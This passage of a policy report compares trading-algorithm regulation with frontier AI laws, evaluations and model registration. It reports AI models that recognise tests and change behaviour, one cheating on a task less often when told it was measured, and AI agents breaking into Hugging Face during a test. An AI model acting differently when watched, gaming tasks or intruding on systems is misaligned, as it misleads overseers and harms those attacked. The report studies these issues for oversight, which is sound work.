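| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Company filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalties are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of a developer just above the threshold. New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

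New York has put the office that handles frontier AI disclosure inside a financial supervisor, and the disclosure statement it collects resembles the notification that trading firms send under MiFID II. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. It gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the New York Legislature requires the office to publish a list of the companies that have filed. The payments news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that registration had opened.

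A developer with one frontier model would file much the same statement as a developer with ten. The office learns from the statement whom to contact, but has to look elsewhere to learn about the models. It can add reporting requirements by regulation, a power that would have been familiar to the CFTC's opponents. Developers also pay the office's running costs.

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the audit fee to the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and take no copies.

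The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may also redact the copy they receive. The FCA, by contrast, can demand a trading firm's full records.

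The audit addresses a weakness in the trading certifications, because its signatory must describe the method and evidence behind the result. But it tests compliance with the law's requirements, which include following a framework that the developer wrote. An auditor could find full compliance with a threshold set too high to matter, as Merrill's reviewers did with its order limits.

### Federal attempts to override the states

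A federal law could still override these state laws. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a clause in the annual defence bill that would have overridden state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the bill without that clause.

Two later drafts took up the idea. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state laws but give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. That blocking power would be closer to approval before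 use than anything in MiFID II. Neither draft had displaced the state laws by early December.

The federal government could also challenge a state law in court. After Illinois passed its law in July, the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the federal government had not yet challenged California's or New York's. The firm thought Illinois's law was more open to challenge because of its audit requirement.

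California, New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal regime by letting developers meet an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reports. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require comparable independent audits.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws and requires more of the information to go to the authorities. Providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, and have a policy for respecting copyright. They must also publish a summary of the training content, which the state laws do not require. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk".

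The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it applies no revenue test. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Commission must publish a list of these models, whereas New York lists companies.

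Most large developers show compliance through the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance in another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, the developer sends its safety framework and a detailed report on each covered model to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risk acceptable, which tests it ran and what outside evaluators found. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. Signatories publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

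The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights falls under the five-day limit even if nobody is hurt, but in California the developer might never have to report such a theft.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026, and models on the market before the duties started have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, and it can request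 access to the model, including its source code. The EU therefore has roughly the power over AI models that the CFTC failed to obtain over trading algorithms.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, to December 2027 for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not propose postponing the duties for general-purpose models.

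### Inside one framework and one system card

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

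OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53, a later law, sets a far lower threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, applies the framework to one model. It covers refusals of harmful requests, the restricted environment in which the model runs code, and its performance on tests of each tracked ability. For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested the model on known software flaws, a simulated company network, and exercises in which it must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. An outside firm ran further tests. The card also describes safeguards such as monitoring conversations and restricting some uses to vetted customers.

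OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so. Test results alone did not settle whether the model had reached that level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had, but could not rule it out. Readers learn both the decision and the reasons for it.

The card soon led to a dispute about compliance. A watchdog, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required at this level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from undermining human control. OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and said they were needed only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, thought the case might become the first test of the law, and quoted a spokesperson who was "confident in our compliance".

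In this case, a small non-profit was able to compare a public promise with a public report within days of the release because the card disclosed the missing safeguard. If OpenAI had left that out, nobody outside the company would have had a document showing that the safeguard was missing.

### How good the disclosures are

Researchers have graded developers' documents in several ways, mostly before SB 53 took effect, so the results are a baseline for the new laws.

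Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or at what point it would pause development. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52 percent. No company had agreed to meet these demanding criteria, so the specific gaps matter more than the total scores.

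*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero might still guard its weights well and prefer not to explain how.

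Transparency may also have declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall in the average may be due to changes in the index, which had new indicators and included some companies for the first time.

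These studies measure how much developers say and how specific they are, but none could establish whether the statements are true. A supervisor that has only a trading firm's self-assessment faces the same limit.

Timing is easier to check. Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025, in a release it described as experimental, and published the first model card about three weeks later. SB 53 now requires developers to publish the report before or at release, so anyone can check compliance by comparing the two dates.

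### Set beside the trading rules

| | Trading algorithms in the EU and UK | Frontier models under the state laws | Models with systemic risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | The firm that uses the algorithm | The developer | The provider that puts the model on the market |
| Unit described | The firm, with details of algorithms on request | The company in its framework, each model in its transparency report | Each model |
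| Main reader | The supervisor | The public, with the state for incidents and internal use | The AI Office |
| Is the text public? | No | Mostly, with redactions | Mostly not, apart from the training summary and some other summaries |
| What triggers an update | The yearly self-assessment, or a material change | A new or substantially modified model, or a material change to the framework | A material change, and regular reviews under the Code |
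| Independent record of behaviour | The exchange's order records, with algorithm identifiers | None | None, but the Commission can test the model |

The last row matters most because a supervisor can check what a trading firm wrote about its algorithms against records the firm does not control.

The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the developer's log of its use. The developer owns the log and decides what to keep, within the limits of privacy law, and the state laws give no authority routine access to it. The developer has no such log for copies that other people run from published weights.

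The Commission's power to test a model only partly closes the gap. A test can show what the model is able to do at the time, but it doesn't show what the model did in use, as an order record does for a trading program, including when the program went wrong.

Outsiders have some independent information. A company that an AI agent attacks has its own records. Staff who assess serious risks can also report problems, and SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against them for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Both sources depend on somebody noticing a problem and choosing to report it, whereas an exchange records every order automatically.

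## Can the way trading algorithms are tested serve for general AI models?

The way trading algorithms are tested can serve only in part for general AI models. A trading firm tests a program that it will run itself, in a market whose rules it knows. The developer of a general AI model needs to know what other people could do with it, and a test that finds nothing may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The precautions around the tests, such as starting small and retesting after a change, carry over better.

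| Trading practice | What the firm checks | Closest AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance testing | The program exchanges messages correctly with the exchange | Checking that a model sends valid requests to other software |
| Behavioural testing | The program does no harm in a simulated market, even a turbulent one | Giving the model invented tasks and conversations |
| Capacity stress test | The firm's systems can handle twice their recent peak | Load tests on the servers that run the model |
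| Limited first deployment | The program works as expected with small orders | Release to a limited group of users |
| Retesting after changes | The new version still behaves properly | Repeating evaluations on each new version |

### Conformance testing

An exchange sets exact rules for the messages it accepts, so a conformance test can check whether a trading program follows them. AI developers can run similar checks. If a hotel connects a model to its booking system, a test can catch nearly all formatting mistakes, such as putting the date in the wrong field. But the model could still send a valid request to cancel every booking, just as a trading program can pass its conformance test and then trade recklessly.

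Even this narrow test caused problems. One response to the consultation that ESMA reported on in 2021 described exchanges' certification tests as complex, slow and poorly focused on what mattered. Firms sometimes had to build special versions of their software just for the test, which defeated its purpose because the exchange was testing a program that nobody would use for trading.

Testers of AI models sometimes need a version other than the public one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. If testers used only Fable, a refusal could hide an ability available to Mythos users. They need Mythos to measure the ability and Fable to measure the safeguards.

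### Behavioural testing in simulated markets

Exchanges must offer their members a test environment, but few of these resemble a real market. Some respondents told ESMA that the environments suited only connection checks, simple algorithms and some stress tests. Many wanted more realism, including better data, the same message capacity as the live exchange, real share codes instead of dummy ones, and enough buyers and sellers to trade with. Most respondents still considered them fit for purpose, mainly for checking an algorithm's basic logic. Firms often built their own simulations for harder questions.

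One respondent warned that replaying old market data is not enough. Suppose the Amsterdam firm replays a day on which the French share fell from €20 to €18.40. In the test, its program sells 50,000 shares at €19, but the recorded price does not respond. In a live market, the sale might push the price down and trigger other firms' programs. The respondent wanted simulations in which algorithms could interact, as two did in the Eurodollar quoting loop.

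Exchanges and investment firms disagreed about who should build these simulations. Exchanges thought only the firm could vouch for its algorithm, while firms thought exchanges were best placed to recreate conditions on their own platforms. Others pointed out that a firm often needs to simulate several exchanges at once, which no single exchange can do.

RTS 7, the companion regulation for exchanges, requires members to explain to the exchange how they tested their algorithms, as well as certify that they did so. RTS 6 does not repeat the requirement, and a number of investment firms seemed unaware of it.

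AI developers also use simulations and their own version of the replay. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers proposed in 2025 to take a real conversation, remove the model's last answer and have the new model write another, so that the test starts from something a real user wanted. If the test runs for several turns, it has the same weakness as replayed prices, because the recorded user cannot react to the new answers.

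The range of situations is also far wider for a general model, which may receive any text, image or file. A trading simulation can reproduce much of the harm. The firm can run the same simulated day with and without its program and compare the price swings. But if a general model explains a laboratory technique, testers cannot tell from the text alone whether the reader would have managed the technique without the explanation.

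General AI models are also harder to contain during testing. A trading program in a sealed test environment can only send orders to a simulated exchange. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

### Defining disorder, or stating an outcome

Under RTS 6, an algorithm must not contribute to "disorderly trading conditions", but the regulation doesn't define the term. ESMA proposed a definition in 2020: circumstances that compromise the fair, orderly and transparent execution of trades. Few respondents supported it. Critics said that no definition could cover every type of market, that this one added nothing to the existing wording, and that disorder can occur without compromising trading. ESMA dropped the proposal in 2021, concluding that firms seemed to manage without a definition.

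ESMA had also suggested detailed guidance on test scenarios. A slight majority opposed it, while supporters wanted results that supervisors could compare across firms. ESMA's compromise was to state the outcomes tests should ensure, such as no contribution to excess volatility, and let each firm choose its method. It left the change for a later revision of RTS 6.

If a rule named the result to test for, such as excess volatility, a supervisor would know what every firm had tested for, even if their methods differed. AI developers' capability thresholds similarly specify a result, such as serious help with a cyberattack, and leave the choice of test to the developer. But a firm can measure excess volatility from prices in a simulation, and an exchange can measure it afterwards. Serious help is harder to measure because it depends on who receives it, what they already know and what else they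 could have used.

### A target of 80,000 and a target nobody knows

The capacity test has an exact target. If a firm handled 40,000 messages in its busiest second of the past six months, it must show that its systems can handle 80,000 a second. Engineers generate that many messages and check whether the systems keep up.

The target can still be too low. A few respondents to ESMA's consultation objected to the fixed six-month period, pointing to the volatile markets of early 2020. If the firm's traffic had jumped to 100,000 messages a second that March, passing the test at 80,000 would not have protected it. But the firm would have known how far the test fell short, and its next test would have run at 200,000.

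AI developers can run this test almost unchanged by sending their servers twice the usual number of requests. A pass means the service should stay up on a busy day, but the test doesn't measure the model's abilities.

Capability evaluations, like tests of trading algorithms, push a system towards its limits, but nobody knows in advance where an AI model's limits are. Suppose a model tries 300 times to break into a practice network and fails every time. If its true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be about 5 percent (0.99^300). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, testers can therefore rule out success rates above about 1 percent, but not lower ones. If users later made a million such attempts, a rate near 1 percent would mean about 10,000 successes.

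A much lower rate would also matter, but the test would probably miss it. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, 300 attempts would produce no successes 74 percent of the time, while a million attempts would produce about 1,000 successes.

More testing narrows the range of plausible success rates. If a long run of attempts all fail, three divided by the number of attempts is a good estimate of the highest plausible rate. For 10,000 failures, that is 0.03 percent, or 300 successes in a million attempts. To rule out rates above one in a million, testers would need about 3 million failures in a row, which is hardly practical if each attempt takes an hour.

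The figure of a million attempts is only an illustration, and many successful attempts might do little damage. The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent and that users' attempts resemble the testers'. The second assumption is much weaker, because some users will find better methods than the testers did.

### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Suppose the testers in the example now give the model better instructions, specialist software and more time, and it succeeds in 12 of 300 attempts, or 4 percent. The model has not changed, but the earlier ceiling of 1 percent applied only to the first set-up. Running that set-up another 10,000 times would have made the testers more confident in the 1 percent ceiling without showing that the model could exceed it under better conditions.

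When a model fails a test, it fails under a particular set-up. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for hacking, therefore treats a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because outsiders with more computing power, better software around the model or different ideas may get more out of it. It recommends that developers present their results this way and publish the test conditions with them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, similarly treats a capability claim without those conditions as a claim about one test configuration.

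One way for developers to decide when they have tested hard enough is to match the effort a likely attacker could make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75 percent on this point. The company's framework lists techniques such as further training on the tested skill and connecting the model to useful tools, and it ties the effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. But it does not specify those resources, so readers cannot judge whether the effort was enough.

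Trading tests also depend on effort, since a firm that replays only calm days will learn little about how its program behaves in a crash. But the firm decides how the program will run, and its hard blocks limit the damage from anything the tests missed. Rivals may exploit the program's weaknesses, but they can't give it new tools or instructions.

Outside evaluators can add effort and fresh ideas, within the limits of the access they get. METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.2 can do AI research, using access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. The main evidence was one research task, plus Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

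METR did the assessment carefully and explains its limits openly. It was not paid, and it wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Still, part of the evidence came from the company it was assessing, much as a trading firm may depend on its vendor's account of a test.

### Models that can tell they are in a test

The selling program from 2010 would have followed the same 9 percent rule in a simulation as on the real exchange. A general model may notice signs that a task is artificial and act differently. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness."

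Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 of them from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' families of closed models, the newest scored highest.

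These results show that models can answer the question correctly when researchers ask it directly, but a model that can do so may never consider the matter during an ordinary task. The real sessions came from public collections, which may differ from a developer's traffic. The method also relies on the models answering honestly.

Other researchers examined the models' internal activity instead of asking the models directly. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that models represent tests and real use differently without being trained to, and concludes that test results may not accurately predict behaviour in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found this difference in all six models it studied. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity scored above 0.7 on the same kind of scale.

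It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test much more often than earlier models, but that the effects on its behaviour had been modest so far. The company's November figures for Mythos 5.2 are more concerning. In 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, a reviewing system linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

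cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company gave little indication of how those choices changed, in direction or in size. The objection matters for anyone who wants to correct the test results. If awareness makes a model more cautious, the audit understates bad behaviour in real use. If the model treats a simulation as harmless and takes more risks, the audit overstates it.

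A small experiment points towards the first possibility. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions stated that the task measured its behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and used a single task for the comparison, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

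Evaluation awareness is another reason to doubt what the 300 failed attempts show. A model that recognises it is being tested might do worse than it would for a determined user, and the statistical ceiling would not reveal this. Testers can at least look for signs of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in real use. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, which covered attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The developer cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

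Li and colleagues recommend measuring evaluation awareness as standard practice and reporting it alongside safety results. A reader could then give less weight to a good score on a test that models easily recognise.

### Limited first deployment

A supporter of the trading approach could answer that firms never relied on tests alone. RTS 6 also requires a firm to limit a new algorithm's first live trades, because simulations miss things. In the earlier example, the Amsterdam firm capped its market maker's holding at 2,000 shares worth €20 each, so a fault in its buying would put at most about €40,000 at risk. The FCA found in 2025 that firms released algorithms slowly and in phases.

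AI developers can do something similar without knowing a model's full capabilities, by starting with few users and watching closely. Anthropic applies the same caution differently, by reserving the less restricted of its two versions for organisations that pass its verification programmes. It does not limit how many people use the model.

Releasing an AI model to a small number of users gives weaker protection than limiting a trading algorithm to small positions. A cap on shares limits the loss directly, but a cap on users limits only the number of chances for something to go wrong, and one answer to the wrong person could cause serious harm. A small trial may also miss rare problems. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 requests, a trial of 10,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. At a million requests a day, the same fault would appear about ten times daily.

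A staged release also works only if the developer can stop it, which is impossible once the developer has published the model's weights. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that developers of such models should do elicitation testing before release, because they will have no control afterwards.

### Learning from each real failure

The FCA praised the practice of adding each new period of market stress to the test data. This practice transfers well to AI because testers can record what went wrong and test for it next time, without having to predict everything that could go wrong.

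AI developers have begun to revise their risk assessments after real events. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against people's intentions from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A trading firm makes a similar judgement when it decides that problems on a single afternoon call for a wider review of its algorithms.

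Testing only for the last failure would be too narrow. Knight Capital guarded only against a repeat of its 2011 quoting error, and then had a different failure. An AI developer that adds a test for one break-in could likewise miss the next if it comes by another route. AI developers also have too few failures to learn from, because they may never hear about crimes committed with their model's help.

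### Testing the version that people will use

When a trading firm changes an algorithm, the European Commission lets it scale its review to the size of the change. AI developers can almost directly adopt ESMA's advice on retesting retrained components, since further training can change what a model does even if the developer meant to alter only its tone.

Outside evaluators often need to start before the model is finished. METR recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic announced the model on 9 November. Any changes in those 47 days could have made the released model stronger or weaker than the one METR examined. Early access gives evaluators more time and lets the developer act on what they find, so a ban on testing snapshots would do more harm than good. The developer could instead state which version produced each result and let evaluators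 repeat a few key tests on the final version.

That would deal with changes the developer makes, but a model's abilities can also grow without any change to the model, such as when a customer connects it to new software or writes better instructions. ESMA's advice to firms covers similar cases, such as a new data supplier or a second exchange, but in those cases the trading firm makes the change and knows when to retest. An AI developer that hosts its model may notice new kinds of use in its logs. If people run their own copies, the developer may learn of a new ability only when someone publishes it or misuses it.

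## Which registration, documentation and access rules would carry over to AI models?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the EU's trading rules are a good pattern for regulating other software. *Control of Algorithms in Financial Markets* (Spindler, 2020) presents them as a blueprint for regulating other algorithms, because they focus on how a firm organises its checks before and after each trade and monitors trading in real time. Others think the rules are already out of date for trading itself, now that firms use machine learning.

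### The blueprint and its critics

The controls that Spindler describes work even if nobody understands the algorithm. A cap of 1,000 shares stops an oversized order whether it came from a one-line rule or a neural network. *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024) found that EU lawmakers have already copied part of this approach, since the AI Act's risk management duties for high-risk systems largely follow Article 17 of MiFID II, but in more detail.

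Azzutti (2026), also one of the regime's main critics, argues in *AI Governance after MiFID II* that RTS 6 assumes fixed programs whose behaviour a firm can validate before release. Suppose the Amsterdam firm's market maker retrains itself every night on that day's trades. Nobody edits the program, and each night's change is too small to count as a substantial update. After three months it may quote quite differently from the version the firm tested. The firm may also be unable to describe the strategy to a supervisor, because its own developers don't fully understand it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) similarly criticises the rules for financial models for assuming that one validation is enough.

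Ghetti, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Why Europe Needs a ‘MiFID III’ for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, add that MiFID II has no binding rules on designing AI models or tracing their decisions, and does not cover software developers. They want a new law to make ESMA's advice binding. Azzutti would instead rank trading systems by risk and, in *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, proposes judging them by their methods, their capability and how much depends on them.

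Ranking by sophistication can misjudge risk. *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), an Oxford thesis, argues that the EU regime wrongly assumes simpler execution algorithms carry less risk. The selling program of 2010 was very simple. Likewise, an older AI model with access to a hospital's network could do more damage than a frontier model that can only chat.

The two camps mostly address different parts of the rules. The blueprint's best feature is the automatic check on each order, such as the hard blocks that stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken basket. Those checks need orders in a standard form, and general AI models produce nothing so uniform. The critics object to the tests and descriptions, which are the parts that AI laws have borrowed. Their point about constant change applies less to general models than to a program that retrains every night, since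 developers normally keep a model's weights fixed between releases. Opacity is a stronger objection for general models, because nobody can fully describe what one will do.

### Registering each model

A European notification discloses only that a firm trades by algorithm. India registers individual algorithms, but its scheme is poorly suited to programs that keep adjusting their own rules. A register of programs works only if each program stays the same long enough to be recorded. General models meet that condition fairly well, because a developer names each release and can keep the old weights.

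Early registration schemes required very little of developers. President Biden's 2023 order required them to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but no model exceeded that threshold when *AI Model Registries* (2024) reviewed the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The review concluded that registration in the United States, the EU and China did not yet give governments adequate insight into models' capabilities, design, computing use or security.

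A register of AI models would be more useful than a list of companies like New York's, because developers also use models internally that they have not released. A list of companies may add little, since the state AI laws probably cover no more than a dozen or so developers, all of them well known. By comparison, ESMA counted 246 notifications from trading firms to their home authorities.

A developer should register each set of weights when its staff first use it for real work, and add a sub-entry for every combination of safeguards it offers. A company with one original model and three refined versions, each offered with two safeguard settings, would have four entries and eight sub-entries. This avoids the kind of dispute that arose in algorithmic trading over whether a firm has one strategy or 6,000. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which share an underlying model, would be two sub-entries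 of one entry.

Each entry should also include a fingerprint, a short code that a standard formula calculates from the file of weights. Changing even one number in the file changes the code, so an inspector can confirm that a file is the one the developer registered.

Officials can review such a register more easily when it has few filings. If ten developers each filed on four sets of weights a year and an official needed two weeks to review each filing, the work would take 80 weeks, or about two full-time posts. But most European authorities never asked for self-assessments, even when they had only a few firms to ask, so the law should require a specific office to read the filings.

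### Inventories and owners

By 2025, specialist trading firms kept fairly good inventories of their algorithms, and the FCA found that some listed the risk limits for each one. Their records of controls were weaker, and in some cases nobody had documented who owned a pre-trade or post-trade control.

An inventory is useful because a trading firm runs its algorithms itself and can switch any of them off. An AI developer can also switch off models on its own servers, but not the copies that others run from published weights. For published weights, an inventory entry can record only when and where the developer published them.

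Ownership is also harder to assign for AI models. One developer may understand all of a market maker's logic, but hundreds of people contribute to a large model and none of them can explain everything it does. An AI inventory should therefore name who has the authority to withdraw the model and who is responsible for each safeguard and its last test.

Knight Capital considered Power Peg discontinued, but the code was still on its servers. To avoid the same mistake, an AI developer should list every model version that can still run, including old ones. The list should also cover versions under evaluation, since OpenAI was only testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

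The company can keep the inventory in-house, as British banks do, and give the supervisor access to it. This removes most of the concern about trade secrets, because rivals would never see the inventory.

### Changes that add up

Trading firms decide for themselves what counts as a material change, so a run of small changes can escape retesting. The retesting rule works best where the firm makes the change and can measure it, such as raising a limit from 10,000 shares to 10,200. An AI developer also knows when it changes the weights, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. A short period of extra training can alter a model's behaviour more than a long one.

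The trigger should therefore depend on what the model does. Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 short cybersecurity tasks on every version. The last fully tested version solved 20 percent of them, and the next four solve 22, 25, 27 and 31 percent. If a full retest is required only when the score moves more than five points from the previous version, none of these updates triggers one, because the largest change is four points. If the developer instead compares each version with the last fully tested one, the third update triggers a retest at 27 percent.

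With only 100 tasks, chance could easily move a model's score by five points between two runs. The developer would need to replace some tasks regularly, because a model may have seen them in training. After each replacement, it would need to run the old and new sets side by side once so that the scores remain comparable.

A score can't capture changes outside the company, such as a customer connecting the model to new software. Requiring a full retest every six months, even if the weights are the same, would help. Continuous monitoring could catch some problems sooner. *The Agentic Regulator* proposes control modules that run beside each model and feed information to a firm-wide monitoring layer, and it describes a case study in which such layers quarantine trading agents that have begun to spoof. For a general model, somebody would first have to define the behaviour the modules should look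 for, which is much easier for spoofing than for chatbot misuse.

### Self-assessment, duty by duty

Supervisors could spot topics missing from trading firms' self-assessments because they could check the text against the duties listed in RTS 6. They struggled to compare firms because each chose its own format. Azzutti also counts the lack of standard documentation among the regime's main gaps.

Most respondents to ESMA's consultation opposed a standard format for self-assessments, but FIA (2021), responding on behalf of exchanges and clearing firms, asked for a "principles-based template" to make supervisory practice simpler and more consistent.

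State laws already list the subjects that an AI developer's safety framework must cover, but most of these duties only require the developer to describe an approach, and almost any description satisfies them. "Compliant" would therefore mean even less in an AI self-assessment than it does under RTS 6. For each subject, the developer should instead state what it did, what it found, where the evidence is and what it has not yet tested.

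### One entry, written twice

Suppose an invented developer, Larch, files this entry on the cybersecurity risk of its new model, Larch 4:

"Larch 4 underwent extensive testing by internal and external experts. The results did not show a significant increase in risk, and we have put robust safeguards in place."

No later event could prove this entry wrong, because "significant" and "robust" have no agreed meaning. A supervisor also cannot compare it with a competitor's entry. Larch could rewrite it as follows, with some items public and others only for the supervisor.

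| Item | Larch's new entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Larch tested version 4.0.3 in March 2027 and released 4.0.5 in April, after further training on tone | Public |
| Ability | Breaking into a practice network of 20 machines without human help. Two other developers use the same network | Public |
| Conditions | 300 attempts with safeguards off, each with up to ten hours and $200 of computing | Public |
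| Method | The instructions and tools that worked best, which two engineers spent six weeks developing | Supervisor |
| Result | 12 successes, or 4 percent. Larch 3 had two under the same conditions | Public |
| Threshold | 30 successes would have required stronger safeguards before release | Public |
| Awareness of testing | The model mentioned a possible test in 41 attempts | Public |
| Released version | One success in 30 repeat attempts with 4.0.5 | Public |
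| Safeguards | 9 of 500 disguised requests got through | Number public, requests for the supervisor |
| Not tested | Several copies of the model working together | Supervisor |
| Records | Logs of all 300 attempts, the name of the person who keeps them, and the fingerprints of both versions | Supervisor |
| Next full test | September 2027, or earlier if the score on the short tasks moves more than five points | Public |

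If a rival reports 30 successes in 300 attempts on the same network, with a limit of $50 per attempt, a supervisor can see that its model succeeded more often on a quarter of the budget. The gap between the two models is therefore probably wider than the scores suggest. The figures would not be comparable if the rival had used a different network, so a few shared tests are more useful than a shared layout.

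The supervisor can also check the entry afterwards by repeating 20 of the attempts with Larch's own method. If the true success rate is 4 percent, it should see about one success, and four or more would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. If it did see four or more, Larch would have to explain the difference. If someone later used Larch 4 in a real attack, investigators could check whether the attacker had relied on something Larch tested or on several copies working together, which Larch had not tested.

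Showing the test method only to the supervisor addresses the fear that public filings will teach misuse. A criminal learns little from a result of "12 of 300", but might learn a lot from the instructions that produced the 12 successes. However, outsiders then have to trust the supervisor to examine the method. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI over a missing safeguard only because the company had published the relevant facts. A developer should therefore have to publish at least the threshold, the result and the decision that followed.

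Requiring more detail also gives a developer more ways to be wrong, which was Richard Gorelick's objection to Regulation AT. If Larch risked a fine for admitting that it had not tested several copies of its model together, its lawyers would delete the admission. The law could instead require developers to fix the gaps they report by an agreed date, and penalize only gaps they knew about and left out.

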